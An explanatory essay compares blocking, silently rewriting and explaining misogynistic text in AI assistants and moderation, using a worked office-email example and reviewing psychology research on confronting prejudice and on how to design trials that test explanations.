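# Explaining, Rewriting or Blocking Misogynistic Text: What Explanations Achieve

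## Blocking, rewriting and explaining: the responses and how to compare them

When somebody writes something misogynistic, or asks a language model to write it, a content moderation system can block the text, rewrite it, or explain to the writer what is wrong with it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), which reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, describes outright removal as still the most prominent tool on social platforms. Language models have made rewriting and explaining easy, since they can do both while the writer is still drafting. It is harder than it looks to find out whether an explanation changes what people believe and do beyond what blocking or rewriting would have achieved.

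### One message, five responses

Suppose an office worker, Mark, pastes this draft into an AI assistant and asks it to polish the wording:

> Hi Dan, I don't think Priya should get the team lead job. She's good at what she does, but she's too emotional to lead, and people need somebody steady in charge. Can we talk about Tom instead?

The assistant could block the request:

> I can't help with this message.

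Mark now knows that the assistant objected to something, but he has to guess what. He might guess that it avoids personnel matters. He can also send the draft unchanged, because an assistant's refusal, unlike a platform's, doesn't stop the message from going out.

A silent rewrite would hand him this, with no comment:

> Hi Dan, I'd like to discuss the team lead role. Priya does strong work, but I have some reservations about whether the position suits her, and I think Tom would be a steady lead. Do you have time to talk this week?

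The rewritten email drops the stereotype but keeps the recommendation. Dan gets a more respectable case against Priya, without the one phrase he might have questioned. Mark may look better too. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 readers judged them blind. Writers seemed more competent and more positive when they had used AI. The study used political paragraphs, so applying its result to Mark's email is a guess, though a reasonable one.

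A notice reports that a system has flagged or removed text, and gives no reason or only the name of a rule:

> We flagged this message under our Respectful Workplace policy.

A short explanation says what the problem is and leaves the draft alone:

> Calling Priya "too emotional to lead" relies on the stereotype that women can't control their feelings well enough to hold authority. She could lose the job over it without Dan hearing anything about how she works.

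An explanation with a suggested rewrite goes one step further:

> Calling Priya "too emotional to lead" relies on the stereotype that women can't control their feelings well enough to lead. It could keep her from getting the job without Dan hearing anything about how she works. If something she did worries you, you could tell Dan what it was: "Hi Dan, before we choose a team lead, I'd like to talk about [what happened, and what Priya did]. I'd want to ask both her and Tom how they would handle it."

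The blank in that last version matters. If Mark can't fill it in, he has found something out.

Blocking and silent rewriting are both corrections that stop or change the text without saying why it is a problem. An explanation tells the writer what the text implies, whom it harms or which norm it breaks, and it can come with or without a correction. Two related terms come from research on people rather than software. Confrontation means telling a person that something they said or did was prejudiced, and counterspeech is a public reply that opposes a hateful or prejudiced message.

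AI companies have already taken positions on some of these responses. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, includes a user who asks for a roommate advertisement excluding white people. The approved reply combines explanation with rewriting, since it declines to write the exclusion, briefly says that it would be discriminatory, and supplies an advertisement without it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for the assistant Claude, requires less. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself but should be open about not helping. A block without an explanation would satisfy that rule, but a silent rewrite probably wouldn't. Both documents describe aims, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI's models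 don't yet meet all of its aims.

### What makes the message misogynistic

Scholars dispute the definition of misogyny. Strathern and Pfeffer (2022), in *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, define it as hatred or prejudice against women. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, a competition to build software that detects sexism, keep "misogyny" for expressions of hate and use "sexism" more widely, to include subtle prejudice. The wider sense suits Mark's email, which contains no overt hatred.

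Explicit misogyny is hostility to women stated openly, for example in slurs or threats. Implicit misogyny is hostility or belittling that the reader has to infer from sarcasm, insinuation or shared stereotypes. Strathern and Pfeffer divide explicit misogyny into four classes, including calls for violence and gendered insults, and implicit misogyny into seven, including sarcasm, distrust of a woman's account and accusations of bad motives. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) adds that readers also need background knowledge to recognise insinuations about women's competence and emotionality. Mark's sentence uses emotionality to deny competence. *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* (2024) includes a similar remark, "She must be on her period", and spells out its hidden premise that women are irrational or overly emotional during their periods. The harm comes from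 that premise, which no single word reveals, and this is also why software has more trouble with implicit misogyny than with slurs.

Mark's email is a borderline case. Kirk and colleagues' scheme has four categories and eleven finer types. Under it, the email could count as a "descriptive attack" (a negative description of a woman's abilities or character) or as a gender stereotype, which the scheme places under the milder heading of "animosity". Mark might answer that it is neither, because Priya shouted at two people last week and he would write the same about a man. A reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether he is right. If the email has been misjudged, an explanation gives Mark a claim about his words that he can dispute, which a block does not.

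Misogynistic text also differs in the attitude behind it. Ambivalent sexism theory, which the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske proposed in 1996, divides prejudice against women into hostile and benevolent forms. *A systematic review of the ambivalent sexism literature* (2023) describes hostile sexism as a view of women as manipulative competitors who want power over men, and benevolent sexism as a chivalrous view of women as pure but weak, deserving protection as long as they conform. Researchers measure both with a questionnaire, the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory. More than 15,000 people in 19 nations had completed it by the time Glick and Fiske published *An ambivalent alliance*. In *Benevolent and hostile sexism in a shifting global context*, Barreto and Doyle give "women seek to gain power by getting control over men" as a sample statement of the hostile form and "women should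 be protected by men" as one of the benevolent form.

Countries with more hostile sexism tend to have more benevolent sexism too. Hostile sexism disparages women who step outside traditional roles, including professionally successful women, and Mark's email leans that way. If he had written instead that he'd hate to see Priya put through so much stress, she would still lose the job. Barreto and Doyle report that people see benevolent sexism as harmless. An explanation of that version would therefore first have to persuade Mark that there was a problem. A research summary by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) suggests that hostile sexism may be easier to change, and adds that attempts to change either form are rare.

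### Whose words they are

Mark wrote the draft himself and holds the opinion, or was at least ready to sign it, so an explanation could change his mind. On a public forum, bystanders might also learn from the explanation, but nobody else sees it when the draft is private. The Model Spec lets an assistant paraphrase or correct text the user supplied, even if it would have to refuse to write the same text from scratch, on the grounds that the user already has the text and little extra harm follows. The assistant may not add new disallowed material.

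If Mark had typed only "write an email arguing that women are too emotional to lead", the model would be putting his intent into words. The Model Spec's rule against demeaning people for their gender would then apply, with exceptions for critical or educational uses. What Mark could learn from an explanation depends on why he asked. A man with a grudge might type the same request as a trainer preparing a workshop on bias, who would already know what the explanation says.

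The case is different again if Mark asks for a neutral reference for Priya and the model adds, unprompted, that she is caring but can get emotional. This is a realistic worry, since *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* points to evidence of systematic stereotyping in generative AI output. Mark has expressed no view for an explanation to correct, so it can at most make him wary of the model's output. The developers have the most to learn from it, because they can change the model.

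Even warning users may achieve little. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people took part in two experiments on writing with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side of an issue. The users' attitudes moved towards that side. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. But warning people about a tool is quite different from telling Mark what is wrong with a sentence he wrote.

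### What could change

Suppose Mark reads the explanation and sends Dan the suggested version. His expression, meaning what he says in a given setting, has changed, but his attitude, meaning what he believes about women and authority, may not have. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) measured the two separately in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant configured to argue one side. Five hundred independent judges rated the opinions in the posts, and the writers then gave their own opinions in a survey. Both shifted, but the posts alone could not have shown whether the writers had changed their minds or merely accepted the assistant's sentences.

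Behaviour is what Mark does afterwards, such as the emails he writes next month or how he votes on a hiring panel. Studies of platforms usually measure one narrow part of it, reoffending, which means posting more text that breaks the same rules after an intervention. The title of the Nextdoor paper distinguishes what other users see from what the offender does later, and one can change without the other. The same paper describes an earlier trial on Twitter in which a prompt to reconsider an offensive reply reduced both the sending of that reply and later offensive tweets. But an explanation could also provoke reactance, the urge to resist a message that feels like a threat to one's freedom, and Mark might then send the original out of spite, or the explanation might only teach him to write "lacks the temperament" next time.

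Many studies instead measure whether people find moderation fair. Cai and Naderi (2024), in *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, asked 200 American users of Reddit and Twitter how just moderation decisions seemed. *Common sense or censorship*, an experiment with 2,870 people, varied whether a deletion came with no explanation, a link to the community guidelines or a specific explanation, and recorded how participants perceived the moderators. Fairness matters in its own right, and unfair treatment may drive people away, but a user who thinks a removal is fair could still post the same thing again.

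The last outcome is users leaving, which can distort the other measures. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of the Reddit community ChangeMyView, frames its hypotheses around users who continue to participate after a removal. This restriction is sensible, but it can make explanations look more effective than they are. For example, 200 of 1,000 users who receive explanations might reoffend if they all stayed. If 100 of those 200 quit in annoyance, the reoffending rate among the remaining 900 is about 11% instead of 20%, although nobody has learned anything. The platform has less misogynistic text, but the 100 who left may be writing the same things elsewhere.

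### The comparison that would answer the question

To learn what an explanation adds, a researcher has to randomly assign users to two groups, give both the same correction, add the explanation for only one, and follow everyone long enough to see what they do next. Comparing people who received an explanation with people to whom nothing happened would not show this. The invented percentages below illustrate why. They give the share of users who reoffend within three months.

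| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Text goes out unchanged | 20% | 17% |
| Text blocked | 14% | 14% |

A platform that blocks posts and explains why, and compares those users with users it left alone, would see reoffending fall from 20% to 14% and might well credit the explanation. In this example the block did all of it. The six-point difference is the sum of two steps:

(explained and blocked − untouched) = (blocked − untouched) + (explained and blocked − blocked)

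or −6 = −6 + 0. Only the last term belongs to the explanation, and estimating it takes the bottom-left cell, the group whose text was blocked without a word. Studies that leave out that cell can't supply the figure, however large they are.

Medical researchers call the full table a two-by-two factorial trial. *When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?* explains that participants are randomly assigned to neither treatment, one, the other or both. *MCMTC*, a guide to designing digital interventions, gives an example with 400 people and two components, daily text prompts and weekly online sessions. Each component is switched on or off, which puts about 100 people in each of the four cells. *Evaluation Methods Applied to Digital Health Interventions* describes a trial that tested goal setting and rewards as separate ways of getting people to walk more,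 because an earlier study had combined them and left it unclear which one worked.

In the invented table, the explanation cuts reoffending by three points when the text goes out and by nothing when the text is blocked. The usual analysis compares everyone who received a component with everyone who didn't, which *Reporting of factorial trials of complex interventions in community settings* calls analysis "at the margins". It averages each column (15.5% with explanations, 17% without) and finds a reduction of 1.5 points, which applies in neither case. When two treatments interact like this, the analysis has to compare cells "inside the table", and each such comparison uses only half of the participants.

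In Mark's case, rewriting needs its own row, since a silent rewrite and a block may teach different things. The "no explanation" column could mean either saying nothing or sending a notice. If one group receives an explanation and the other receives nothing, any difference might come from being contacted at all, so the cleanest test of the reasons themselves compares an explanation with a notice. People should be randomly assigned individually, rather than message by message, because what someone learns from one explanation could affect their later posts. The results also have to include people who leave. A platform may refuse to let misogynistic text through to fill the top row, but the most important comparison is in the bottom row.

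Existing categories of moderation don't always separate correcting from explaining. A University of Vienna summary of a study by Andrea Wiesner contrasts non-interactive moderation, such as deleting comments or blocking users, with interactive moderation, such as guideline reminders and counterspeech. Non-interactive moderation usually corrects without explaining and interactive moderation often does the reverse, so comparing them varies both correction and explanation. The division is fine for the purpose of Wiesner (2026), *Tackling (misleading) incivility online*, which was to find out which kinds of moderation 572 Austrian internet users preferred.

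A project by ETH Zürich and the Swiss newspaper Blick comes much closer to the ideal. According to re:publica (2024), a Berlin conference on digital society, the researchers study users whose toxic comments Blick did not publish. They compare the newspaper's default of giving no feedback with three different email responses, one of them generic, and track how the users comment afterwards. Every comment in the comparison stays unpublished, so only the feedback varies.

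## Theories of why an explanation might change someone

Suppose the commenters who received one of Blick's emails went on to write fewer toxic comments than those who heard nothing. They might have learned something, felt guilty, or noticed that somebody was reading. We would know from the trial that the feedback worked, but not which of these happened. This matters because learning probably depends on reasons, while a block with no explanation is enough to show people that somebody is reading. There are at least six accounts of how such a message could change a person. Each is a chain of steps, so we can ask which step would fail for Mark, who wants to tell Dan that Priya is "too emotional to lead".

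### Missing knowledge

The simplest theory is that Mark doesn't see what his sentence implies. He thinks he is only describing Priya. The explanation shows him that the phrase draws on a stereotype about women, and because he wants to be fair, he changes the sentence and notices similar ones later. A block leaves him to guess what was wrong, and a silent rewrite teaches him even less, unless he compares the two drafts and works out why the phrase was removed.

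This account suits implicit misogyny best, because a man who types a slur usually knows that it is one. It also assumes that Mark wants to be fair and could be if he knew how. Schmader, Dennehy and Baron (2022), in *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail*, argue that people keep stereotypes out of their behaviour when they want to, realise in the moment that they need to, and are able to. An explanation mainly helps people realise that they need to act, which is narrower than knowing their own prejudices. Their example is a hiring manager who values diversity but also looks for "cultural fit", without noticing that this favours people who resemble the existing staff.

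People can become more aware of bias without changing their behaviour. Schmader and colleagues describe a field study by Chang and colleagues, in which employees of a large professional services firm watched an hour-long video about gender bias, bias in general or open communication. Those who saw either bias video, which included strategies for controlling bias, acknowledged gender bias more readily and expressed more support for women. But when they later had the chance to mentor new employees or nominate someone for recognition, they did no more for women than those who saw the video on open communication. This result may not apply to a remark about a sentence Mark is about to send, which is much more specific and immediate than an hour of general instruction. The remark could improve this email even if he soon forgot it, but he would have to remember it for longer to improve the next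 one.

### Guilt, if the criticism seems valid

Mark may know the stereotype, disapprove of it, and still have written the sentence. In the psychologist Margo Monteith's model of how people regulate their own prejudice, noticing such a gap between their standards and their behavior makes people feel guilty, stop, and think back over what happened. They come to link the guilt with the things that were present at the time, which Monteith calls "cues for control". When they meet these cues again, they slow down and choose a different response. Mark's cue might be the word "emotional", or comparing a woman with a man for a job.

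Monteith, Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues tested the chain in four experiments in *Putting the Brakes on Prejudice*. Participants paused, felt guilty and reflected when cues were expected to form. When the cues appeared later in a different task, participants hesitated again and responded with less racial bias.

People often don't notice when they fall short of their own standards, so somebody else may have to point it out. Mallett, Monteith and Hildebrand (2022), in *Confronting intergroup biases*, extended the model to criticism from others and called it VIDOCC, for "validity and impugnment as determinants of other-confrontation consequences". On their account, the person criticised makes two judgements at once. If he thinks the criticism is valid, he compares what he did with his own standards, feels bad about himself and curbs the bias. If he thinks the critic is trying to make him look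 prejudiced, he gets annoyed and dislikes the critic.

Mark could make both judgements, resenting the assistant but still dropping the stereotype. Hildebrand's (2022) dissertation, *The Role of Trust in Reducing Confrontation-Related Social Costs*, found that confronting people reduced their later expressions of bias in all three studies, although it also tended to turn them against the critic. In an earlier experiment that Hildebrand describes, this hostility had grown five to seven days later. People were less hostile when they trusted the critic, whether through an existing friendship or a short trust-building exercise. Mark may trust an AI assistant to correct his punctuation but not to judge his character.

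A block makes no claim that Mark could accept as valid or dispute, which gives an explanation an advantage. *Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (Wood, Persson and colleagues, 2025), a review of experiments on confrontation, found no clear difference between confronting sexism and confronting racism. This is slightly surprising, since the VIDOCC framework's developers expect people to find criticism of sexism less valid than criticism of racism. A reviewer suggested to Wood and colleagues that experiments on sexism may compensate for this because they often include concrete evidence, describe the harm or appeal to norms. If so, the reasons given in a confrontation account for some of its effect.

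When Wood and colleagues wrote, nobody had directly tested whether people have to see criticism as valid before it changes them. The evidence for the later steps is better. Confronted people report more guilt and rumination, and several studies link these to the fall in bias. The review also found that confrontation reduced people's use of stereotypes but not the prejudiced beliefs they reported. This roughly fits Monteith's model, which describes how people learn to stop themselves from responding in biased ways.

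Pressing people harder may not help, because they find it threatening to learn that they have acted with bias and often defend themselves instead of reflecting (Vitriol and Moskowitz, 2021). According to Wood and colleagues, people often react defensively even to objective computerised feedback. Too much guilt may also backfire. *Effects of Promotion and Compunction Interventions on Real Intergroup Interactions* has the subtitle *Promotion Helps but High Compunction Hurts*, and compunction is the psychologists' word for this kind of guilt. If an assistant called Mark a misogynist, he could easily reject the charge, whereas the claim about his phrase is harder to dismiss.

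### What other people do and approve of

Mark might also stop because he realises how others would react to the sentence. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, a study of littering, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished descriptive norms (what people do) from injunctive norms (what people approve or disapprove of). The two can conflict, for example if Mark's colleagues talk about women as he does but the company's policy condemns it.

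McDonald and Crandall (2015) write in *Social norms and social influence* that people who conform to a descriptive norm tend to change in a way that seems genuine, while those who conform to an injunctive norm are more often strained and ambivalent. Both kinds of norm matter a great deal for what people are willing to say. In one set of studies they cite, the correlation between a group's norms about expressing prejudice and its members' willingness to express it reached 0.96.

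Injunctive norms could lead Mark to keep the remark to himself because he learns that others disapprove and cares what they think, even if nobody persuades him that it is wrong. A block that he recognises as disapproval might therefore work almost as well as an explanation, so this account gives little reason to prefer explaining. A silent rewrite conveys no disapproval to Mark, but it does change what Dan reads. If an assistant cleaned up everyone's emails, people in the office might come to believe that nobody there talked about women that way.

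Explanations that mention descriptive norms can backfire. McDonald and Crandall describe a study in which households that learned they were using less energy than their neighbours began to use more. Adding a smiley face, a small sign of approval, removed the effect. Similarly, telling Mark that "many managers describe women this way" might reassure him that he is normal. "Most managers here give a specific example" would be better, if it were true.

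The source of a norm also matters. McDonald and Crandall report that people follow a group's norms when the group is important to them. An AI assistant isn't one of Mark's colleagues, so its disapproval matters only if he takes it as a sign of theirs. There is also little evidence that confrontation works by strengthening norms. Wood and colleagues report that confrontations emphasising norms appear no more effective than others. They also describe two studies by Li and colleagues in which people watched a White person object to bias. Observers came away believing that norms against bias were stronger when the bias was against Mexican job candidates, but only Black observers did so when it was against Black people.

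Norms can change people's behaviour without changing their beliefs. In Rwanda, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied radio soap operas that portrayed friendly relations between Hutus and Tutsis. Listeners became more accepting of intermarriage and more tolerant of dissent, but their own attitudes towards the other ethnic group did not change. *Toleration and prejudice‐reduction* summarises the justification-suppression model, in which norms similarly suppress the expression of an antipathy that remains. But people may internalise these norms. McDonald and Crandall cite research in which younger university students became more internally motivated to suppress their prejudices as they came to identify with their university.

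### Fair reasons and unwelcome pressure

Guilt requires Mark to agree that he did something wrong, but compliance under the psychologist Tom Tyler's theory of procedural justice does not. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the theory as saying that people comply more readily with rules they regard as legitimate and fairly enforced. Under this theory, giving reasons shows Mark that the decision follows from a rule and not from somebody's whim. This makes the rule-maker seem fairer, so he goes along with the decision even if he thinks it is mistaken. A notice that names the rule could do part of this, but it wouldn't show him how the rule applies to his words.

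This theory suits platforms because they make and enforce rules. It fits less well when an assistant is polishing a private email, because Mark never agreed to let the assistant decide what he may tell Dan. If his employer had configured the assistant to apply workplace policy, there would at least be an authority for the assistant's reasons to support.

The psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of reactance predicts the opposite response to the same message. Mark resents the interference and restores his freedom by sending the original or something worse. A block is the plainest threat to his freedom. A silent rewrite can't provoke him unless he notices it, but then he may feel tricked as well as constrained. An explanation that leaves the draft unchanged doesn't restrict him, although a long one can still feel like a telling-off. In their observational study of Reddit, Zhou and colleagues found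 that elaborate explanations were associated with less resistance in routine cases but could backfire after serious violations.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory helps to say when reasons will feel like pressure. People act more willingly, and keep it up for longer, when they see a point in what they are doing than when someone is making them do it. *Ironic effects of anti prejudice messages* applies this distinction to prejudice and cites evidence that people who avoid prejudice mainly to satisfy others show more racial bias than those who value it for themselves. The wording of an explanation could therefore matter as much as its content. Compare these two:

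> You must not describe women as emotional. Remove this sentence.

> What you send is your decision. You may have a good reason to worry about Priya, but this sentence doesn't give Dan that reason, and it repeats a stereotype that often counts against women.

Both object to the same sentence, but only the second gives Mark a reason he could adopt as his own. If he adopts it, he gains the kind of standard that Monteith's chain requires. Zhou and colleagues also predict, from self-determination theory, that people who lose autonomy disengage, so Mark might stop using the assistant.

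### Steering Mark or teaching him

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff distinguish nudges from boosts. A nudge arranges a situation so that people are likely to choose well but can still choose otherwise, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. A boost builds a skill that people can use by themselves, such as reading medical statistics. One way to tell them apart is to remove the intervention, since people should drift back to their old behaviour after a nudge but keep a skill at least for a while.

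A silent rewrite works much like a nudge, because the better email becomes the default and Mark could still restore his own. It is less open than the fruit in the canteen, which everyone can see. A platform's block removes the option, so it isn't a nudge. An explanation can be a nudge or a boost. "Are you sure you want to send this?" nudges Mark towards stopping. An explanation becomes a boost if it gives him a test he can reuse, such as asking whether he would write the same sentence about Tom, or what exactly Priya did. The blank in the suggested email from the first section works this way, because Mark has to supply the incident himself.

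If the boost succeeds, Mark should write better appraisals of other women even when the assistant is off. Silent rewriting should bring no such improvement, and it might make him more careless because the assistant always catches the problem. A study that only observes people while the tool is running can't distinguish these effects. The drawback of a boost is that it requires Mark's cooperation, and he opened the assistant to polish an email rather than to learn.

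### Six sets of predictions

The table applies all six accounts to Mark's email, where the explanation comes without a correction. The last column shows what the explanation would do if Mark already knew his words were hostile and did not mind.

| Account | Block | Silent rewrite | Explanation | Explanation, if he knows and does not mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Little change; he has to guess | No change unless he compares drafts | Change, if he wants to be fair | No change |
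| Self-regulation and VIDOCC | Little guilt; no charge to assess | No guilt | Guilt and later restraint, if he finds it valid | Irritation with the critic |
| Social norms | Restraint, if he cares who disapproves | None in Mark; readers see fewer such remarks | Similar to a block; stronger if it invokes people he respects | Restraint while others can see |
| Procedural justice | Compliance if the rule already seems fair | Distrust if he finds out | More compliance, even if he disagrees | Some compliance, if he respects the authority |
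| Reactance and self-determination | Resistance or leaving | None unless he notices | Depends on how much choice it leaves | Resistance likely |
| Nudge and boost | Stops this message at most | Better email now, no lasting skill | Lasting skill, if he learns a reusable test | No use of the skill, or use of it to avoid detection |

The theories make different predictions even if Mark means well. If he only lacks knowledge, an explanation should help about equally whether or not the assistant also blocks the email. Procedural justice theory suggests that an explanation helps most after a block, because the assistant then has a decision to justify. Self-determination theory suggests that it helps most without a block, because Mark can still choose what to do. A two-by-two trial could test these predictions, since each implies a different interaction between explaining and blocking. More than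 one theory could be right, though, so a small overall effect could be the result of two large effects that cancel out.

### Writers who know and do not mind

The accounts differ most over a writer who understands exactly what he is implying. Among such writers, Schmader and colleagues distinguish the apathetic from the hostile. An apathetic Mark recognises the stereotype but wants Tom to get the job and can't be bothered to find a fairer argument. He may hold egalitarian values but be putting his own interests first for now. Schmader and colleagues observe that the harm can feel too small, distant or abstract to make him act. Telling him that Priya could lose the job might be enough to change that, even though it teaches him nothing about stereotypes.

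A hostile writer wants to express misogyny. In *The motivation to express prejudice*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2015) argue that some people feel driven to express prejudice, rather than merely lacking a reason to avoid it. They developed a questionnaire to measure this drive and tested it in seven studies with more than 6,000 participants. High scorers were relatively likely to resist pressure to support programmes that bring groups together, even after the researchers accounted for their attitudes. The questionnaire concerned prejudice against Black people and gay men, so applying the findings to misogyny is an inference, though it's hard to see why women would be an exception.

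An explanation that supplies missing knowledge tells this writer nothing new, and one that relies on guilt may not have the intended effect. *Explanation and intergroup emotion* (2007) summarises research in which people low in prejudice felt compunction on learning that they had fallen short of their standards, while highly prejudiced people felt only general discomfort. In *Self-Directed Versus Other-Directed Affect as a Consequence of Prejudice-Related Discrepancies*, Monteith, Devine and Zuwerink report two studies of attitudes to gay men. Highly prejudiced participants held fairly unprejudiced standards for responses that were controllable and plainly unacceptable, but when they broke those standards they felt negative towards other people rather than themselves. Monteith and colleagues concluded that the standards reflected what others expected of these participants. An explanation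 would therefore remind such a writer of a rule that he thinks belongs to other people.

The theories of norms and reactance do conflict over social pressure. Disapproval might keep a hostile Mark quiet, or it might provoke him. His response probably depends largely on whether he can avoid being seen. Forscher and colleagues note that people who have little personal objection to prejudice, but want to look unprejudiced, are especially negative towards other groups when they can escape censure. Mark could escape it by emailing a sympathetic Dan privately. On a public forum, a block at least keeps the text away from the women it is about, however the block affects its writer.

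An experiment by Plant and Devine, which Forscher and colleagues recount, suggests that people with little personal objection to prejudice but a strong wish to look unprejudiced want instruction that helps them hide their prejudice. Before meeting a Black partner, participants could spend as long as they liked on a programme that would supposedly alter their prejudice. People of this kind spent a relatively long time on it when told it would reduce prejudice their partner could detect, much less when told it would also reduce undetectable prejudice, and the longest when told it would reduce the detectable kind and increase the undetectable kind. An explanation that taught a hostile Mark only which phrases people notice would give him the same kind of help.

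## Laboratory experiments on confronting and teaching people about sexism

Psychologists have tested parts of these theories by getting people to say something prejudiced, pointing it out to some of them, and comparing how the two groups behave afterwards. Wood and colleagues pooled 91 results from 32 such studies. On average, confronted participants showed less bias afterwards than those who weren't confronted, with an effect size of g = 0.54, conventionally considered medium.

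Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals ordinarily differ. This lets researchers combine studies that scored bias in different ways. For example, if scores on a stereotyping test had a standard deviation of 20 points, a g of 0.54 would mean that the confronted group averaged about 11 points lower. The average confronted person would then show less bias than about 70% of people who were not confronted. That is a worthwhile change, but the two groups' scores would still overlap a lot.

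The average effect is estimated fairly precisely, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.67, but the effects in individual studies vary much more. Wood and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.27, a small increase in bias, and 1.34, a very large reduction.

### Stereotypes, behaviour and beliefs

Much of the variation depends on what the researchers measured after the confrontation.

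| Outcome | Number of results | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using or endorsing stereotypes | 45 | 0.71 | 0.58 to 0.84 |
| Behaviour | 10 | 0.50 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| Intentions to control or monitor bias | 10 | 0.41 | 0.19 to 0.63 |
| Prejudiced beliefs | 22 | 0.06 | −0.12 to 0.24 |

The large effect on stereotypes comes mostly from one kind of task, which Alexander Czopp, Margo Monteith and Aimee Mark introduced in 2006. Participants see photographs with short descriptions and say what they infer about each person. For example, "This person can be found behind bars", next to a photograph of a Black man, suggests the answer "criminal", although "bartender" fits just as well. Somebody then points out to some participants that their answers were stereotyped, and everyone does a second round. The confronted participants give fewer stereotyped answers in that round than the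 others.

In an office, this would be like telling Mark what is wrong with "too emotional to lead" and asking him a few minutes later to describe another female colleague. He would probably choose his words more carefully, perhaps because he had thought again about women and authority, or perhaps only because he had learned what this critic objects to. More than 40% of the results in the review come from studies that criticised people for using stereotypes and then measured their stereotyping. Wood and colleagues therefore can't tell whether confrontation works especially well on stereotypes or works best when the test closely matches the criticism.

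Czopp and colleagues argue that even "situational compliance" helps, because it spares the people on the receiving end. This seems right, since Priya gets a fairer hearing if Mark drops the phrase, whatever he believes. But changing his mind would be a larger achievement, and the bottom row of the table gives little evidence that confrontation does that. The studies in that row measured general beliefs with questionnaires such as the Modern Sexism Scale. In one of Czopp and colleagues' three experiments, confronted people later reported less prejudiced attitudes, but the average effect across the 22 pooled results is close to zero. Two sentences about a photograph are perhaps unlikely to change a person's answers to a questionnaire about women in general.

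The figure for behaviour is less reliable than it looks. All ten results come from two papers. In one, participants reported their own efforts to avoid biased behaviour. The other, Kevin Munger's experiment on Twitter users who had posted racist slurs, belongs with the trials on platforms.

### What the critics said

Wood and colleagues also sorted the confrontations by style and found that most had an educational part, in which the critic factually pointed out the biased remark or the harm it does. These educational parts count as explanations. In one study, a discussion leader objected to a remark about girls and maths by saying that it is sexist to generalise about what all women are like. In others, participants read that stereotypes can create inequality, or that people might be upset by assumptions about their race.

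Of the 91 results, 62 came from purely educational confrontations, which had an average effect of 0.60. The effect was 0.43 when the critic was also combative and 0.35 when the critic also expressed personal hurt. These differences could easily be due to chance, so the studies don't show that a calm explanation works better than an angry one, though they suggest that adding anger doesn't help.

The bigger problem is that people in the control groups usually heard no criticism. The effect of 0.54 therefore includes everything that comes with being challenged, such as embarrassment and knowing that somebody is paying attention. A notice without an explanation might have produced much of it. The experiments also didn't block or rewrite anyone's answers, so they fill only the row without blocking in the two-by-two table of blocking and explaining.

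Psychologists don't regard reasons as essential to a confrontation. Ashburn-Nardo, Morris and Goodwin (2008), in *The Confronting Prejudiced Responses (CPR) Model*, count shaking one's head at an offensive joke, which is roughly equivalent to a notice without an explanation. But experimenters have rarely tested anything so minimal. Lewis and Yoshimura (2017) came close by giving one group of participants only a vague hint that some people might object to their answers. Wood and colleagues left this group out of their review because the hint did not clearly confront anyone. That was sensible for a review of confrontation, but it removed the most useful comparison for judging the value of reasons.

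Work by Czopp and colleagues gives indirect evidence on whether the reasons given in a confrontation matter. They varied how hostile the confrontation was and whether a Black or a White person delivered it. Hostile confrontations made people feel worse and dislike the critic more, but stereotyping fell afterwards regardless of the tone or the speaker. In Western Washington University's *Lessons in the Delicate Art of Confronting Offensive Speech*, Czopp gives "That's racist!" as an example of a harsh confrontation and "Shouldn't everyone be treated the same?" as a milder one. The harsh example is hardly more than a label, so if it works as well as the appeal to equality, the reasons may matter less than the challenge. However, at least one of the scripts in the 2006 experiments listed the participant's stereotyped answers back to them, so people knew exactly which words had caused the trouble,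 which is more than most notices tell them.

Kimberly Chaney, a psychologist who has run several of the experiments on confrontation, considers it an open question whether explaining why a remark was racist is more effective than a blunt, angry response (quoted in Ellwood, 2020, *Confronting a person's use of stereotypes about one group reduces their use*).

The most encouraging result for anyone designing an AI assistant is that people don't seem to dismiss criticism just because it comes from software. In 38 of the results, a computer gave participants written feedback on a task they had just done. The average effect was 0.55, about the same as when the critic belonged to the stereotyped group (0.56) and slightly smaller than for other human critics (0.64). However, no experiment in the review compared a computer with a person directly, and the programs only gave feedback on a task, with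 no conversation in which participants could challenge it.

The evidence also applies much better to private messages than to public ones. Wood and colleagues found 61 results for purely educational confrontations in private and only one in public. Mark's exchange with his assistant resembles the private confrontations. These experiments have barely tested what happens when a moderator replies to a misogynistic post in front of other users.

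### Whether sexism is harder to confront

In Wood and colleagues' review, the average effect was 0.69 for bias against Black people and 0.40 for bias against women. The variation between target groups was not statistically significant, and the few experiments that included confrontations about both kinds of bias found no difference. But the gap between the averages is large enough that a real difference remains possible, and other research gives reasons to expect one. People feel less guilty when confronted about sexism than about racism, and they find sexist jokes less offensive than racist ones. According to the Center for American Women and Politics (CAWP) at Rutgers University, people who imagine being confronted about sexism often react with amusement instead of guilt.

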